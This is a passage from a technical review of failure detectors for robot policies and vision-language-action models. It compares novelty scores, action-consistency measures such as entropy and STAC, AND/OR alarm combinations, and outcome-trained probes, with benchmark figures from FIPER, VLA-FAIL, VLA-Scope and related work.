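Even a detector that always knew whether the scene had changed would predict failure with a balanced accuracy of between 0.56 and 0.71. These figures depend somewhat on the mix of scenes. Sorting and stacking had three altered scenes for every unaltered one, and with equal numbers of each, the same detector would score 0.70 on sorting and 0.62 on stacking.

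RND did slightly worse than this imaginary detector in sorting and PushT but clearly better in stacking. Its advantage there must come from something other than recognising altered scenes. It may have responded to events during the rollout, such as a missed grasp, or given higher scores to the more harmful alterations.

Mahato and Ren also rescaled the image's colours, and none of those 100 rollouts failed. The same policy failed 43 times with normal images, so the two sets of rollouts probably differed in something besides colour. That makes it hard to tell whether the colour change itself was harmless.

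In the simulated tasks, RND's average scores were higher for familiar failures than for unfamiliar successes. Römer and colleagues found the same order for their action-based score, although action-based scores generally separated failures from successes less than observation-based scores did.

An average over a whole rollout can hide when the score rose. Suppose a robot scores 1 for ten cycles and then drops the towel. No successful rollout contains a dropped towel, so the robot scores 4 for the next ten cycles, and its average is 2.5. Another robot successfully folds an unfamiliar towel and scores 2 throughout. The robot that failed has the higher average, as it should, but it had the lower score until it dropped the towel.

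In that example, the failure causes the novelty, whereas when an altered scene confuses the policy, the novelty causes the failure. Novelty and failure are correlated in both cases, but novelty gives early warning only in the second. Podolinsky and colleagues similarly suspect that when a detector learns from failed rollouts, training on moments after the failure teaches it to recognise rollouts that have already failed, not ones that are about to.

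### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, made the general case for separating novelty from error. They wrote about networks that classify images, but their definitions carry over to robots. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs for which its output is correct:

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A model's scope is the set of inputs x for which its output f(x) equals the correct answer Ω(x). Out-of-model-scope detection flags inputs outside this set. A perfect monitor would flag every error and nothing else, so each model needs its own monitor. The target of out-of-distribution detection depends only on the data, so it stays the same however good or bad the model is.

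Guérin and colleagues also argue that "out of distribution" has no clear boundary. In one of their examples, an image classifier was right on 94% of normal images, but its accuracy fell to 80%, 55% and 38% as they increased the brightness in three steps. The images from the first step could count as familiar or unfamiliar, and the choice would change a detector's measured performance. It is much clearer whether the classifier labelled an image correctly.

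To measure how much detecting unfamiliar images differs from detecting a classifier's errors, researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using the known origin of each image, and counted how many errors it would catch. They tested 27 sets of unfamiliar images on two networks. When the unfamiliar images showed objects outside the classifier's categories, the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. When the images had been blurred, changed in brightness or deliberately manipulated, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

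The choice of target also changed which monitor looked best. Of the six monitors Guérin and colleagues compared, one was clearly the most sensitive to errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. Similarly, in robotics, the shift detector in *VLA-Scope* has an AUROC of 0.95 for detecting shift but would be a poor failure alarm.

They conclude that monitors should be fitted without the training examples that the model gets wrong. In their test, this raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, and the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 0.68. Römer and colleagues similarly fit RND only to the policy's own successful rollouts. Monitors fitted to demonstrations don't follow this principle, because the demonstrations may include situations that a person handled but in which the policy fails.

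The definition needs some adjustment for robots. An image has one correct label, but several actions may be right for a robot, and it can succeed on one attempt and fail on another from the same observation. Its scope therefore has to depend on how often it succeeds, such as by including all observations from which it succeeds at least 95% of the time. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines scope loosely enough to allow this, as the inputs where the model is acceptably accurate or safe.

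*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses a similar term for a different test. The test checks whether the model's internal representation contains the features on which its output relies, and discards the output if they are missing. Unlike a novelty score, which can rise because something extra is present, such as a spatula, this test responds only when something necessary is absent, such as a visible towel corner. It should cause fewer false alarms over harmless additions, but it would miss a spatula that blocks the robot's path.

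*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong outputs and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar. Most robotics researchers already evaluate monitors this way, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, by counting failed and successful rollouts instead of altered and unaltered scenes. But many monitors are still trained only to recognize familiar inputs, and researchers then test how well they detect failures.

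### The case for stopping anyway

Someone who favours novelty alarms can reply that a later success does not prove an alarm wrong. Policies A and B reproduce the demonstrations equally well, so an operator who has only that evidence cannot tell which one the robot is running before it encounters its first spatula. If a mistake could injure someone, stopping is reasonable even when the robot turns out to be running policy A and would have succeeded.

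Whether a novelty alarm is useful depends on how bad a failure is compared with a stop. Let C be the loss from stopping, H the loss from a failure and p the probability of failure. Stopping is worthwhile when p is greater than C/H, so the alarm changes the decision only if C/H lies between the failure rates in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. For the sorting policy, these rates are 11% and 43%. If a failure is five times as bad as a stop, the threshold is 20%, and the robot should run in familiar scenes and stop in unfamiliar ones. If a failure is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1% and the robot should not run in either. For the PushT policy, the alarm matters only if the threshold is between 60% and 71%.

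The reply is therefore strongest for a policy that almost never fails in familiar conditions. It is also stronger when the operator has no failure rate for unfamiliar conditions. Published failure rates come from tests in which researchers chose the alterations, often so that the task remained possible. These rates poorly predict how often a policy will fail in a situation that nobody anticipated, such as a child reaching into the workspace.

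Benchmarks can also count a rollout as a success when something else has gone wrong. *VLA-Scope* counts a rollout as a success if the simulator reports the task complete within the allowed number of actions. Under a rule like that, a robot that folds the towel but knocks a glass off the table has succeeded. Some alarms that researchers count as false might therefore be useful to people near the robot.

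Guérin and colleagues found that when images showed objects outside a classifier's categories, every alarm from a perfect novelty detector was correct, because the classifier cannot label such objects correctly. The nearest equivalent for a robot is a task that requires a movement its policy cannot produce. Most altered scenes in robot tests are not like this, because the same movements, slightly adjusted, would still work.

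Novelty detection is also useful for checking the failure predictor itself. Ahmed and Begum built a safety system that predicts success from simulated rollouts, and it became unreliable when objects lay further from their usual positions than in those rollouts. A failure predictor that learns from experience can be wrong in unfamiliar conditions, just as the policy can, so an operator needs to know when to stop trusting it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, the European aviation regulator EASA also distinguishes monitoring a system's inputs from monitoring its outputs and its internal representation of the situation.

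A novelty alarm supports telling the operator that the situation is unfamiliar, and slowing or stopping the robot where the possible harm is grave, but it still isn't evidence that the robot is failing. It also doesn't help detect failures in familiar scenes. In the two-coordinate example, any threshold that triggers an alarm for the damp towel also triggers one for every dry towel in the same position.

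## Combining novelty with evidence from the policy's actions

A novelty score doesn't measure how the policy responds to an unfamiliar scene, but the policy's actions give some evidence of this. If a robot meets a towel of a new colour and keeps planning the same clear movement towards the towel's corner, the colour probably doesn't matter. If its plans scatter in many directions, or change from one moment to the next, the colour may have disrupted its planning. FIPER and VLA-FAIL both pair a novelty score with an action-based score. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high, whereas VLA-FAIL raises one when either score is high.

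### Action-chunk entropy

FIPER's action-based score, action-chunk entropy, measures how widely a policy's action chunks scatter when it starts from the same observation but different random noise. Römer and colleagues sample between 30 and 256 chunks in each planning cycle, depending on the task. For each future step, they collect the gripper positions that the samples predict, divide the space into cells of a fixed size and compute the share p of samples in each cell. The entropy of that step, in bits, is

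E = −Σ p · log₂ p

where the sum runs over the cells. The score adds up E over all the steps in the chunk.

The variance of the predicted positions would be a simpler measure of scatter, but it is misleading when a policy has learned several good routes. The table shows three ways 32 samples might be spread along one direction.

| Predicted positions | Entropy | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 in one cell | 0 bits | Close to 0 |
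| 16 in a tight cluster at −10 cm, 16 in another at +10 cm | 1 bit | 100 cm² |
| 4 in each of eight neighbouring cells, 1 cm wide | 3 bits | About 5 cm² |

The two tight clusters could come from a policy that has learned to pass an obstacle on either side, and the even spread could come from one that hasn't learned where to grasp. Entropy is higher for the even spread, as a failure detector's score should be, but variance is about 20 times higher for the two clusters. Agia and colleagues tried variance as an alarm in PushT, where the robot can push the block from several directions. It did poorly because the actions were widely spread in both successes and failures.

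Entropy still rises with the number of good options. A policy choosing evenly among six tight clusters has an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, close to that of the undecided policy in the table. Calibrating on successful rollouts partly corrects for this, because a threshold that varies over time is higher when successful runs also have several options. But the higher threshold makes real indecision harder to detect then. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that highly varied demonstrations could lower the detection rate for this reason.

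Computing the entropy of whole chunks would require far too many samples. With ten cells in each of three directions, one step has 1,000 cells, but a chunk of eight steps has 1,000⁸, or 10²⁴. Even chunks that follow the same route would usually fall into different cells. Computing the entropy of each step separately avoids this problem but counts the same choice repeatedly. If a policy is equally likely to go left or right, with no other uncertainty, and the two routes stay apart for eight steps, the true entropy is 1 bit but the score is 8.

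The result also depends on the size of the cells. If they are too large, all 32 samples fall into one cell and the entropy is 0. If they are too small, every sample has its own cell and the entropy is log₂ 32, or 5 bits, however similar the samples are. FIPER sets the cell size as a fraction of the range of actions in successful rollouts. When Seligmann and colleagues applied the score to VLAs on real robots, they had to make this fraction 50 times smaller for X-VLA than for π0.5.

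### Agreement between successive chunks

Entropy measures the policy's uncertainty in a single planning cycle. A policy can have low entropy in every cycle but still keep changing its plan between cycles. Overlapping action chunks make these changes measurable. If a policy predicts 16 actions and executes 4, the next chunk contains a new prediction for the remaining 12.

STAC, short for statistical measures of temporal action consistency, compares the two predictions. Agia and colleagues reason that a policy implicitly anticipates what it will observe next. If the anticipation is right, the new chunks should resemble the old ones. They sample 32 or 256 chunks per cycle, again depending on the task, and measure how far the old and new samples differ. Their main measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

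D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are overlapping parts of two old chunks, y and y′ are the corresponding parts of two new ones, and E is the average over samples. The function k measures similarity and is 1 for identical movements and close to 0 for very different ones.

Suppose the robot can go round an obstacle on the left or the right.

| Old samples | New samples | D |
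|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 · 0.5 = 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 2 · 0.5 = 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 2 · 0 = 2 |

STAC correctly gives a low score to a policy that keeps both options open and a high score to one that abruptly reverses its plan. But the middle row, where the policy commits to one route, is also normal, because a robot has to commit at some point. Römer and colleagues consider this the main weakness of STAC. In their tests on sorting, stacking and PushT, STAC caught 9%, 35% and 49% of failures, while entropy caught 76%, 84% and 99%. Part of the gap comes from the settings, since entropy also flagged many more successful runs. In PushT the two methods had the same balanced accuracy, 0.71.

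Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of over 0.90 for STAC in PushT. The later test used their published rollouts, but with a window of 15 cycles instead of the original running total. A running total partly measures the length of a rollout, so some of STAC's original accuracy may have come from failures lasting longer than successes.

The best evidence that actions can identify benign novelty comes from the box-closing test, in which a score based on distance in the policy's embeddings flagged every trial with altered boxes. In the same trials, STAC, which measures the consistency of the policy's actions, caught 99% of the failures and flagged 7% of the successes. With familiar boxes, STAC caught all of the few failures, while the embedding score caught a quarter. Another action-based score, which measured how well the policy could remove noise that the researchers had added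 to its actions, caught every failure with altered boxes and flagged 6% of the successes.

### A consistency score from one sample

Sampling dozens of chunks in every cycle is feasible for a small policy but not for a large VLA. Seligmann and colleagues could not run STAC or action-chunk entropy in real time on their VLAs, so they recorded the rollouts and computed these scores afterwards. Their own action-based score, action chunk consistency, needs only the chunk that the policy generates anyway. For each direction of movement d, they compute

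s_d = (average of |old position − new position|) / v_d

and then average s_d over the three directions. The old and new positions are the two predictions for the same moment, and v_d is the distance between the largest and smallest position in the part of the new chunk that overlaps the old one.

Dividing by v_d makes the score stricter when the robot is moving slowly or precisely. If two chunks disagree by 1 cm, the score is 0.05 during a 20 cm movement and 0.5 during a 2 cm movement. A minimum value for v_d prevents tiny disagreements from producing huge scores when the robot is almost still. On the long tasks in LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark with altered scenes, dividing by v_d raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.75 to 0.96 for X-VLA. It made little difference on real robots.

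A single pair of samples can disagree by chance, so the monitor smooths the score over time, giving each new value a weight of 10% and the previous average 90%. The smoothing delays detection. If the disagreement jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed score is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n cycles, so it takes seven cycles to pass 0.5.

Using one sample also has the advantage that committing to a route barely raises the score, because a robot that has started going left will usually keep planning to go left. STAC instead compares the new chunks with all the routes the robot could have taken. Seligmann and colleagues suggest this is one reason their score did better than STAC on nearly all their real tasks. In simulation, the better score depended on the policy. With X-VLA, the area under the precision–recall curve averaged 0.96 for the single-sample score and almost 1.00 for STAC. With π0.5, the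 averages were 0.75 and 0.45.

### Joining two alarms

FIPER warns of failure only when all of its alarms fire (AND), while VLA-FAIL warns when any of them fires (OR). Suppose a novelty alarm flags 40 of 100 successful rollouts, an action alarm flags 30, and 20 rollouts trigger both. AND then gives 20 false alarms and OR gives 50. With fixed thresholds, AND produces at most as many false alarms and detected failures as either alarm alone, while OR produces at least as many.

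The choice between AND and OR also affects the conformal guarantee. If each alarm has a false-alarm rate of at most α, the combined rate stays within α under AND but can reach 2α under OR if the two alarms flag different rollouts. Setting each alarm's limit to α/2 restores the overall limit of α, but for a 5% target this raises the minimum number of successful calibration rollouts from 19 to 39.

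FIPER warns of failure only when the novelty and entropy scores both exceed their thresholds in the same planning cycle. If novelty exceeds its threshold at the start of a rollout and entropy does so only near the end, FIPER gives no warning. Summing each score over a long window makes it more likely that both exceed their thresholds in the same cycle.

Römer and colleagues compared AND with OR for each type of threshold.

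| Threshold | AND: TPR | AND: TNR | AND: balanced accuracy | OR: TPR | OR: TNR | OR: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-timestep | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Conformal band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Constant conformal | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

With per-timestep thresholds, OR caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. With the stricter constant thresholds, it caught 93% of failures and flagged 57% of successes. AND with per-timestep thresholds caught 91% of failures and flagged only 35% of successes, so it was clearly the better choice for these two signals. Römer and colleagues still recommend OR where a failure could injure someone or damage something expensive. They also tried a weighted sum of the two scores, which did no better and required another setting.

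These figures also show that FIPER's novelty alarm, RND, filters out few of the entropy score's false alarms, because it goes off in almost every successful rollout. In the example with 100 successes, the two alarms flag 40 and 30 rollouts, and the total of 70 equals the 50 flagged by OR plus the 20 flagged by AND. In FIPER, OR flagged 95% of successes and AND flagged 35%, so the false-alarm rates of the two alarms must add up to 130%, or more if some rollouts triggered both alarms at different times. Entropy alone, with nearly the same settings as in FIPER, flagged 44%. If the windows were the same for AND and OR, RND must therefore have flagged at least 86% of successes.

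RND has a higher TNR (0.45) when tested alone because that test used a constant threshold. The difference in settings also explains why FIPER detected slightly more failures than RND alone (91% against 89%), which would be impossible if its AND rule had used the same RND alarm.

### FIPER's results by task

FIPER's average balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RND on embeddings and 0.74 for entropy alone.

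| Task | RND | Entropy | FIPER | FIPER: TPR | FIPER: TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Stacking | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| PushT | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Pretzel | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| PushChair | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

In the three simulated tasks, which supplied 1,500 of the 1,540 test rollouts, FIPER was at most 0.01 better than entropy alone. This is the expected result if the novelty part rarely blocks an alarm. Four fifths of the average gain over entropy came from PushChair, where the TNR rose from 0.60 to 0.93. That test had about 13 successful rollouts, so the improvement amounts to about four fewer false alarms.

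All of PushChair's test scenes were altered, so every success was a case of benign novelty. RND flagged 39% of these successes and entropy flagged 40%, but FIPER flagged only 7%. RND and entropy evidently raised most of their false alarms in different rollouts or at different times, which is when combining them with AND helps most. The pretzel task also had only altered scenes, but the improvement was much smaller. RND flagged 33% of successes, entropy 36% and FIPER 30%.

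Requiring both signals delays alarms somewhat. FIPER's correct alarms came after 30% of the time limit on average, compared with 18% for RND and 25% for entropy. FIPER still had the highest TWA of the three, at 0.65, but entropy alone reached 0.63. PCA-kmeans was slightly more accurate than FIPER on stacking (0.75), as was logpZO on sorting (0.67).

### VLA-FAIL's results with OR

VLA-FAIL combines action chunk consistency with the Mahalanobis distance in the VLA's last layer, and warns of failure if either signal flags one. Seligmann and colleagues chose this rule because the two signals tend to catch different failures. Consistency works well for detecting rapid, jerky movements. The Mahalanobis distance is better at detecting a robot that keeps retrying the same action or falls back on a default movement that doesn't suit the scene. It also usually responds sooner because it needs no smoothing.

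They tested two VLAs on six real tasks, usually with 60 to 120 rollouts per task and policy. Every rollout ran until the time limit, even after the robot had succeeded, so that a monitor couldn't detect failures from rollout length. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve.

| Task | X-VLA: consistency | X-VLA: Mahalanobis | X-VLA: combined | π0.5: consistency | π0.5: Mahalanobis | π0.5: combined |
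|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two small blocks | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Put red cubes in a drawer | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Nest one cup in another | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Move a carrot in a toy kitchen | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Stack two T-shaped objects | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Put the named cup in a mixer | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
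| Average | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Seligmann and colleagues emphasise that only the combination does well on nearly every task. Its worst result is slightly better than that of consistency alone, 0.63 against 0.60, but on average consistency alone was practically tied with the combination for X-VLA and better for π0.5. Combining the scores with OR can also make detection worse. On the kitchen task with π0.5, consistency alone separated successes from failures almost perfectly, but adding a much weaker novelty score reduced the result from 0.99 to 0.74.

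The simulated tests on LIBERO-Plus were much larger, with about 2,400 rollouts in each of four task groups. Consistency alone again averaged slightly higher than the combination, at 0.96 to 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.75 to 0.72 for π0.5. With X-VLA, however, the combination detected failures faster. Seligmann and colleagues measure the delay before detection as a fraction of the rollout, averaged across levels of precision, and count a missed failure as a full rollout. The combination's delay was 0.18, compared with 0.27 for consistency alone. With π0.5 the two were about equal, at 0.47 and 0.46, and action-chunk entropy was faster than both, at 0.43.

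VLA-FAIL adds little computing time. On a consumer graphics card, it lengthened each planning cycle from 136 to 139 milliseconds (2.2%) for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds (1.3%) for π0.5.

The case for combining alarms with OR is stronger when their thresholds are fixed. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 successful rollouts to set a constant conformal threshold for each signal, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the share of failures that raised an alarm (TPR) and the share of successes that did not (TNR) for π0.5 on five tasks.

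| Task | Consistency: TPR / TNR | Mahalanobis: TPR / TNR | OR: TPR / TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shaped objects | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.53 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 1.00 |
| Mixer | 0.17 / 1.00 | 0.24 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 1.00 |
| Small blocks | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.86 |
| Kitchen | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.01 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.88 |
| Drawer | 0.50 / 0.75 | 0.61 / 0.88 | 0.69 / 0.67 |

With the T-shaped objects and the mixer, OR caught clearly more failures than either signal alone and raised no false alarms. It also caught more failures in the drawer task, but it flagged a third of the successes and had lower balanced accuracy than the Mahalanobis distance alone. Across the five tasks, balanced accuracy averages 0.78 for OR, 0.73 for consistency and 0.63 for the Mahalanobis distance. Seligmann's group consider these results less reliable than the threshold-free ones, because one unusual calibration rollout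 can raise a threshold so high that most failures fall below it. This probably happened to the Mahalanobis distance in the block and kitchen tasks.

The fixed-threshold results for X-VLA in simulation are hard to interpret. On the long tasks in LIBERO-Plus, the Mahalanobis alarm alone caught every failure, but the reported combination caught only 74%. If the combination goes off whenever either of its two alarms does, it should also have caught every failure, so the 74% figure must come from different thresholds or be an error.

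### What AND and OR assume

Stopping the robot only when both signs appear (AND) assumes that a failing policy will show them at about the same time. Stopping it when either sign appears (OR) assumes that each one alone is good enough evidence.

| Scene and plans | AND | OR | What may be happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scene, steady plans | Silent | Alarm | The robot folds a crumpled towel, or confidently grasps the spatula beside it |
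| Familiar scene, unsteady plans | Silent | Alarm | The gripper wavers above the corner of a flat towel |
| Unfamiliar scene, unsteady plans | Alarm | Alarm | The robot cannot find a corner of the crumpled towel |
| Familiar scene, steady plans | Silent | Silent | The robot folds the towel, or closes its gripper just short of the corner |

Only AND uses steady actions as a reason to disregard novelty. VLA-FAIL still raises an alarm for any scene that is unfamiliar enough, however well the policy performs. Its second signal helps detect failures in familiar scenes but does not prevent false alarms in unfamiliar ones.

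FIPER and VLA-FAIL need opposite rules because their thresholds differ. FIPER's per-timestep thresholds are so sensitive that OR flags nearly every rollout, so AND is needed to remove false alarms. VLA-FAIL's constant thresholds are strict enough that each signal misses many failures, so OR is needed to recover them. If VLA-FAIL had used AND with π0.5 on the small blocks, it would have caught at most 3% of failures, because the Mahalanobis alarm caught no more than that. An engineer who changes the thresholds should therefore reconsider the rule.

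### Policies that are confidently wrong

Neither rule can distinguish a correct plan from an equally consistent wrong one. In the two-coordinate example, policies A and B react differently to a spatula off to one side, and only A's action is right. Each policy always chooses the same action for a given embedding, so its entropy is 0 and nothing makes its successive plans disagree. Entropy measures only the spread of a policy's samples, not whether the demonstrations determine the right action. The AND rule raises no alarm for either policy, so B fails without a warning. The OR rule raises an alarm for both because the embedding is unfamiliar, so the alarm for A, which succeeds, counts as a false alarm.

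A robot that stops by mistake is an extreme case. If all the sampled chunks keep it where it is, the predicted positions fall into one cell and the entropy is 0. Each new chunk also agrees with the last, so consistency gives no warning. FIPER would raise no alarm even in a very unfamiliar scene, once the earlier scores had left its window. VLA-FAIL could still detect the unfamiliar scene, but not a stall in a familiar position. Seligmann and colleagues list confident stopping among the failures that VLA-FAIL can miss. Its consistency score also can't reveal that a robot has ignored its instructions, because the robot can fetch the wrong cup with steady movements.

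Agia and colleagues distinguish these failures, in which a policy steadily does the wrong thing, from erratic ones. Erratic behaviour needs a faster response because the robot may knock something over or end up in a state that is hard to reset. A policy that makes no progress usually leaves more time to react, but detecting it requires a monitor that understands the task. In simulated tests made up mostly of such failures, STAC caught only 44% of failures. They then added a vision-language model that watches video of the rollout and judges whether the robot is making progress, and raised an alarm if either monitor detected a failure. The combination caught 93%, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7%.

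## Learning the difference from recorded outcomes and from language models

Novelty scores and action scores can't distinguish policy A, which copes with a spatula off to one side, from policy B, which is confidently wrong. A few recorded attempts with a spatula would, because A would succeed and B would fail. A person who saw the table and understood the task could also tell a spatula at the edge from one that will snag the towel. Some monitors therefore learn from recorded outcomes, and others use a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images.

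### Flagging only shifts that make the policy worse

The simplest method uses outcomes without embeddings. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), Farid, Veer and colleagues count new conditions as out-of-distribution only if the policy's average cost is higher there than in the training conditions. In their grasping task, the cost is 0 for a successful attempt and 1 for a failed one, so the average cost is the failure rate.

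The test starts from an upper limit on the failure rate in familiar conditions. The failure rate on the training scenes would be too low an estimate, because training has adapted the policy to them, so Farid and colleagues add a margin from PAC-Bayes theory. The margin shrinks with more training scenes and grows as training moves the policy further from a starting distribution chosen in advance. For a robot arm trained on 500 simulated mugs, the resulting limit was 10%, with 99% confidence.

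The robot then makes n attempts in the new conditions. If its true failure rate there is no higher than 10%, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability p of seeing a failure rate of C or more:

p ≤ exp(−2n(C − 0.1)²)

The formula applies when C is above 0.1. The table gives a few cases, with a 5% significance level.

| Attempts | Failures | C | Limit on p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.15 | Undecided |
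| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.03 | Worse than training |
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Undecided |
| 150 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | Worse than training |

The test detects a collapse in performance within a few attempts, but it can need about 150 to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20%. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, it flagged the change after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. A second version uses confidence intervals and can also classify conditions as safe. Engineers choose limits on how often it wrongly flags conditions or wrongly classifies them as safe, and it returns "unknown" when the evidence is too weak.

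The test is designed to ignore novelty that doesn't harm the policy's performance. In a simulated obstacle course for a drone, Farid and colleagues changed the number and arrangement of the obstacles, which barely affected the policy's average performance. Two standard detectors based on the confidence of the policy's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6% of the sets of ten test courses, while the task-driven test flagged 0.1%. The task-driven test also detected a strong fan blowing at a real drone, although wind doesn't appear in the policy's depth images. With narrower gaps between the obstacles, however, ten real flights were too few for the test to reach a conclusion.

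The test can respond only after the robot has failed. Its result also covers a series of attempts, so an operator can learn from it that a policy does badly with bowls, but not that the current grasp is about to fail. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead of actual ones, which would require a model that predicts outcomes.

### Why outcome labels help

Such a model can be a small classifier, or probe, that reads the policy's embeddings and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. The usual baseline is Gu and colleagues' SAFE, which takes a vector from a late layer of a VLA at every step. SAFE-MLP passes each vector through a small feed-forward network and adds up the results over the rollout, while SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Every step is labelled 1 if the rollout failed and 0 if it succeeded, and training penalises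 low scores in failed rollouts and high scores in successful ones. A conformal band then determines when the score triggers an alarm.

The two-coordinate example shows what the labels add. Suppose a third coordinate, z3, is 1 in dim light, and that both z2 (the spatula) and z3 are 0 in all the demonstrations. A distance-based novelty score rises by the same amount for a spatula as for dim light. Engineers now record policy B with and without a spatula off to one side, in bright and in dim light. It fails whenever the spatula is there, whatever the light. They then fit a logistic classifier:

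s = σ(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + b)

The function σ converts any number to a value s between 0 and 1. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log s for a failure and −log(1 − s) for a success. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the sum, over the training examples, of (label − s) times the matching coordinate. The failures with a spatula increase w₂. The failures and successes in dim light push w₃ in opposite directions and largely cancel, so w₃ stays small by comparison. The classifier therefore learns that, for this policy, a spatula predicts failure much more strongly than dim light does.

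If nobody records an attempt with a spatula, z2 is always 0, so the same rule leaves w₂ at its initial value. The classifier's response to a spatula is then arbitrary, as policy B's was. Labels also can't supply information that the embedding lacks. If half the recorded spatulas were in the way, where policy B happens to act correctly, the classifier would score them all near 0.5.

### Which moments to label as failing

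A failed rollout may consist mostly of normal behaviour. Park and colleagues give the example of a robot that grasps a carrot correctly but fails to place it in a bowl. Under SAFE's labels, the successful grasp counts as failing too. Their own method, Hide-and-Seek, needs only the outcome of each rollout, as SAFE does, but uses it differently. For each pair of a failed and a successful rollout, the main part of the loss is

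max(0, m − highest score in the failure + highest score in the success)

This part of the loss is zero once the failed rollout's peak score exceeds the successful rollout's by a margin m, so the classifier can give the correct grasp a low score. A second part finds the sharpest rise in a failed rollout's score and trains the classifier to make the average score after that rise higher than the average before it. Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy up to 11.7% higher than the best earlier classifier's.

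Podolinsky and colleagues instead obtained a failure time for each failed rollout by using Gemini, Google's vision-language model, to mark when the decisive mistake became apparent in the video. This cost about one cent per rollout. Their probe, VLA-TuG, is a recurrent network with 6.6 million parameters. At each planning cycle, it receives the average features of the two camera images and the instruction, and estimates the risk of failure and the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object.

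They compared four ways to label a failed rollout. They measured early warning as the share of failures flagged by the time of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A monitor that flagged rollouts at random from the start would score 20%. The table shows results for GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia, on simulated tasks absent from the probe's training data. The first column covers tasks that combine familiar skills and objects in new ways, and the second covers tasks that need a new skill.

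| Steps labelled as failing | New combinations | New skills |
|---|---|---|
| All steps up to the failure, with later steps left out | 47% | 39% |
| Only the last few seconds before the failure | 37% | 26% |
| The whole rollout, as in SAFE | 31% | 22% |
| The last few seconds before the failure and everything after it | 25% | 17% |

Leaving out the aftermath clearly helps, but it is less clear how to label normal moments in failed rollouts. The best labelling still marks every step from the start of the rollout as failing, which Park and colleagues would call noise, and it beat the labelling that marks only the last few seconds. The measure may favour marking every step, because an alarm counts as early even if it sounds long before anything has gone wrong. A probe can get credit for an early alarm by recognising situations in which the policy often fails.

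### Predicting failure in altered scenes

*VLA-Scope* most directly tests whether a classifier can tell failures from successes in unfamiliar scenes, because all 1,400 of its test rollouts took place in altered scenes. Its failure predictor is a logistic classifier with 53 inputs. Seven encode the type of alteration, as predicted from the first image and the instruction, and 14 summarise the size and smoothness of the actions so far. The other 32 are a compressed form of the average of the VLA's last-layer vectors since the tenth action. The classifier was trained on nine tasks at a time and predicted outcomes on the tenth.

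The predictor's AUROC was 0.69 after 10 actions, 0.77 after 30 and 0.85 after 60. Using only the type of alteration gave 0.67, since moving the camera, for example, usually does more harm than moving the objects. The predictor was therefore only slightly better than this baseline after 10 actions, and its later improvement came from observations of the robot. After 60 actions, removing the VLA's vectors lowered AUROC to 0.79, and removing the action features lowered it to 0.83. SAFE-MLP and SAFE-LSTM, retrained on the same rollouts, reached 0.81 and 0.74.

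The warning comes fairly late. About half the successful rollouts finished between the 90th and the 120th action, so 60 actions is more than halfway through a typical success. An AUROC measured at one moment is also weak evidence of how well an alarm would work if it could sound at any time.

| Alarm rule, up to the 60th action | Failures flagged | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Score is at least 0.5 at the 60th action | 71% | 13% |
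| Score has reached 0.5 at any point so far | 84% | 51% |

The second rule, the usual one for a robot that must stop when the alarm sounds, gives a false alarm in half of the successful runs in altered scenes. Engineers could reduce false alarms by requiring the score to stay high for several steps, but the warning would come later.

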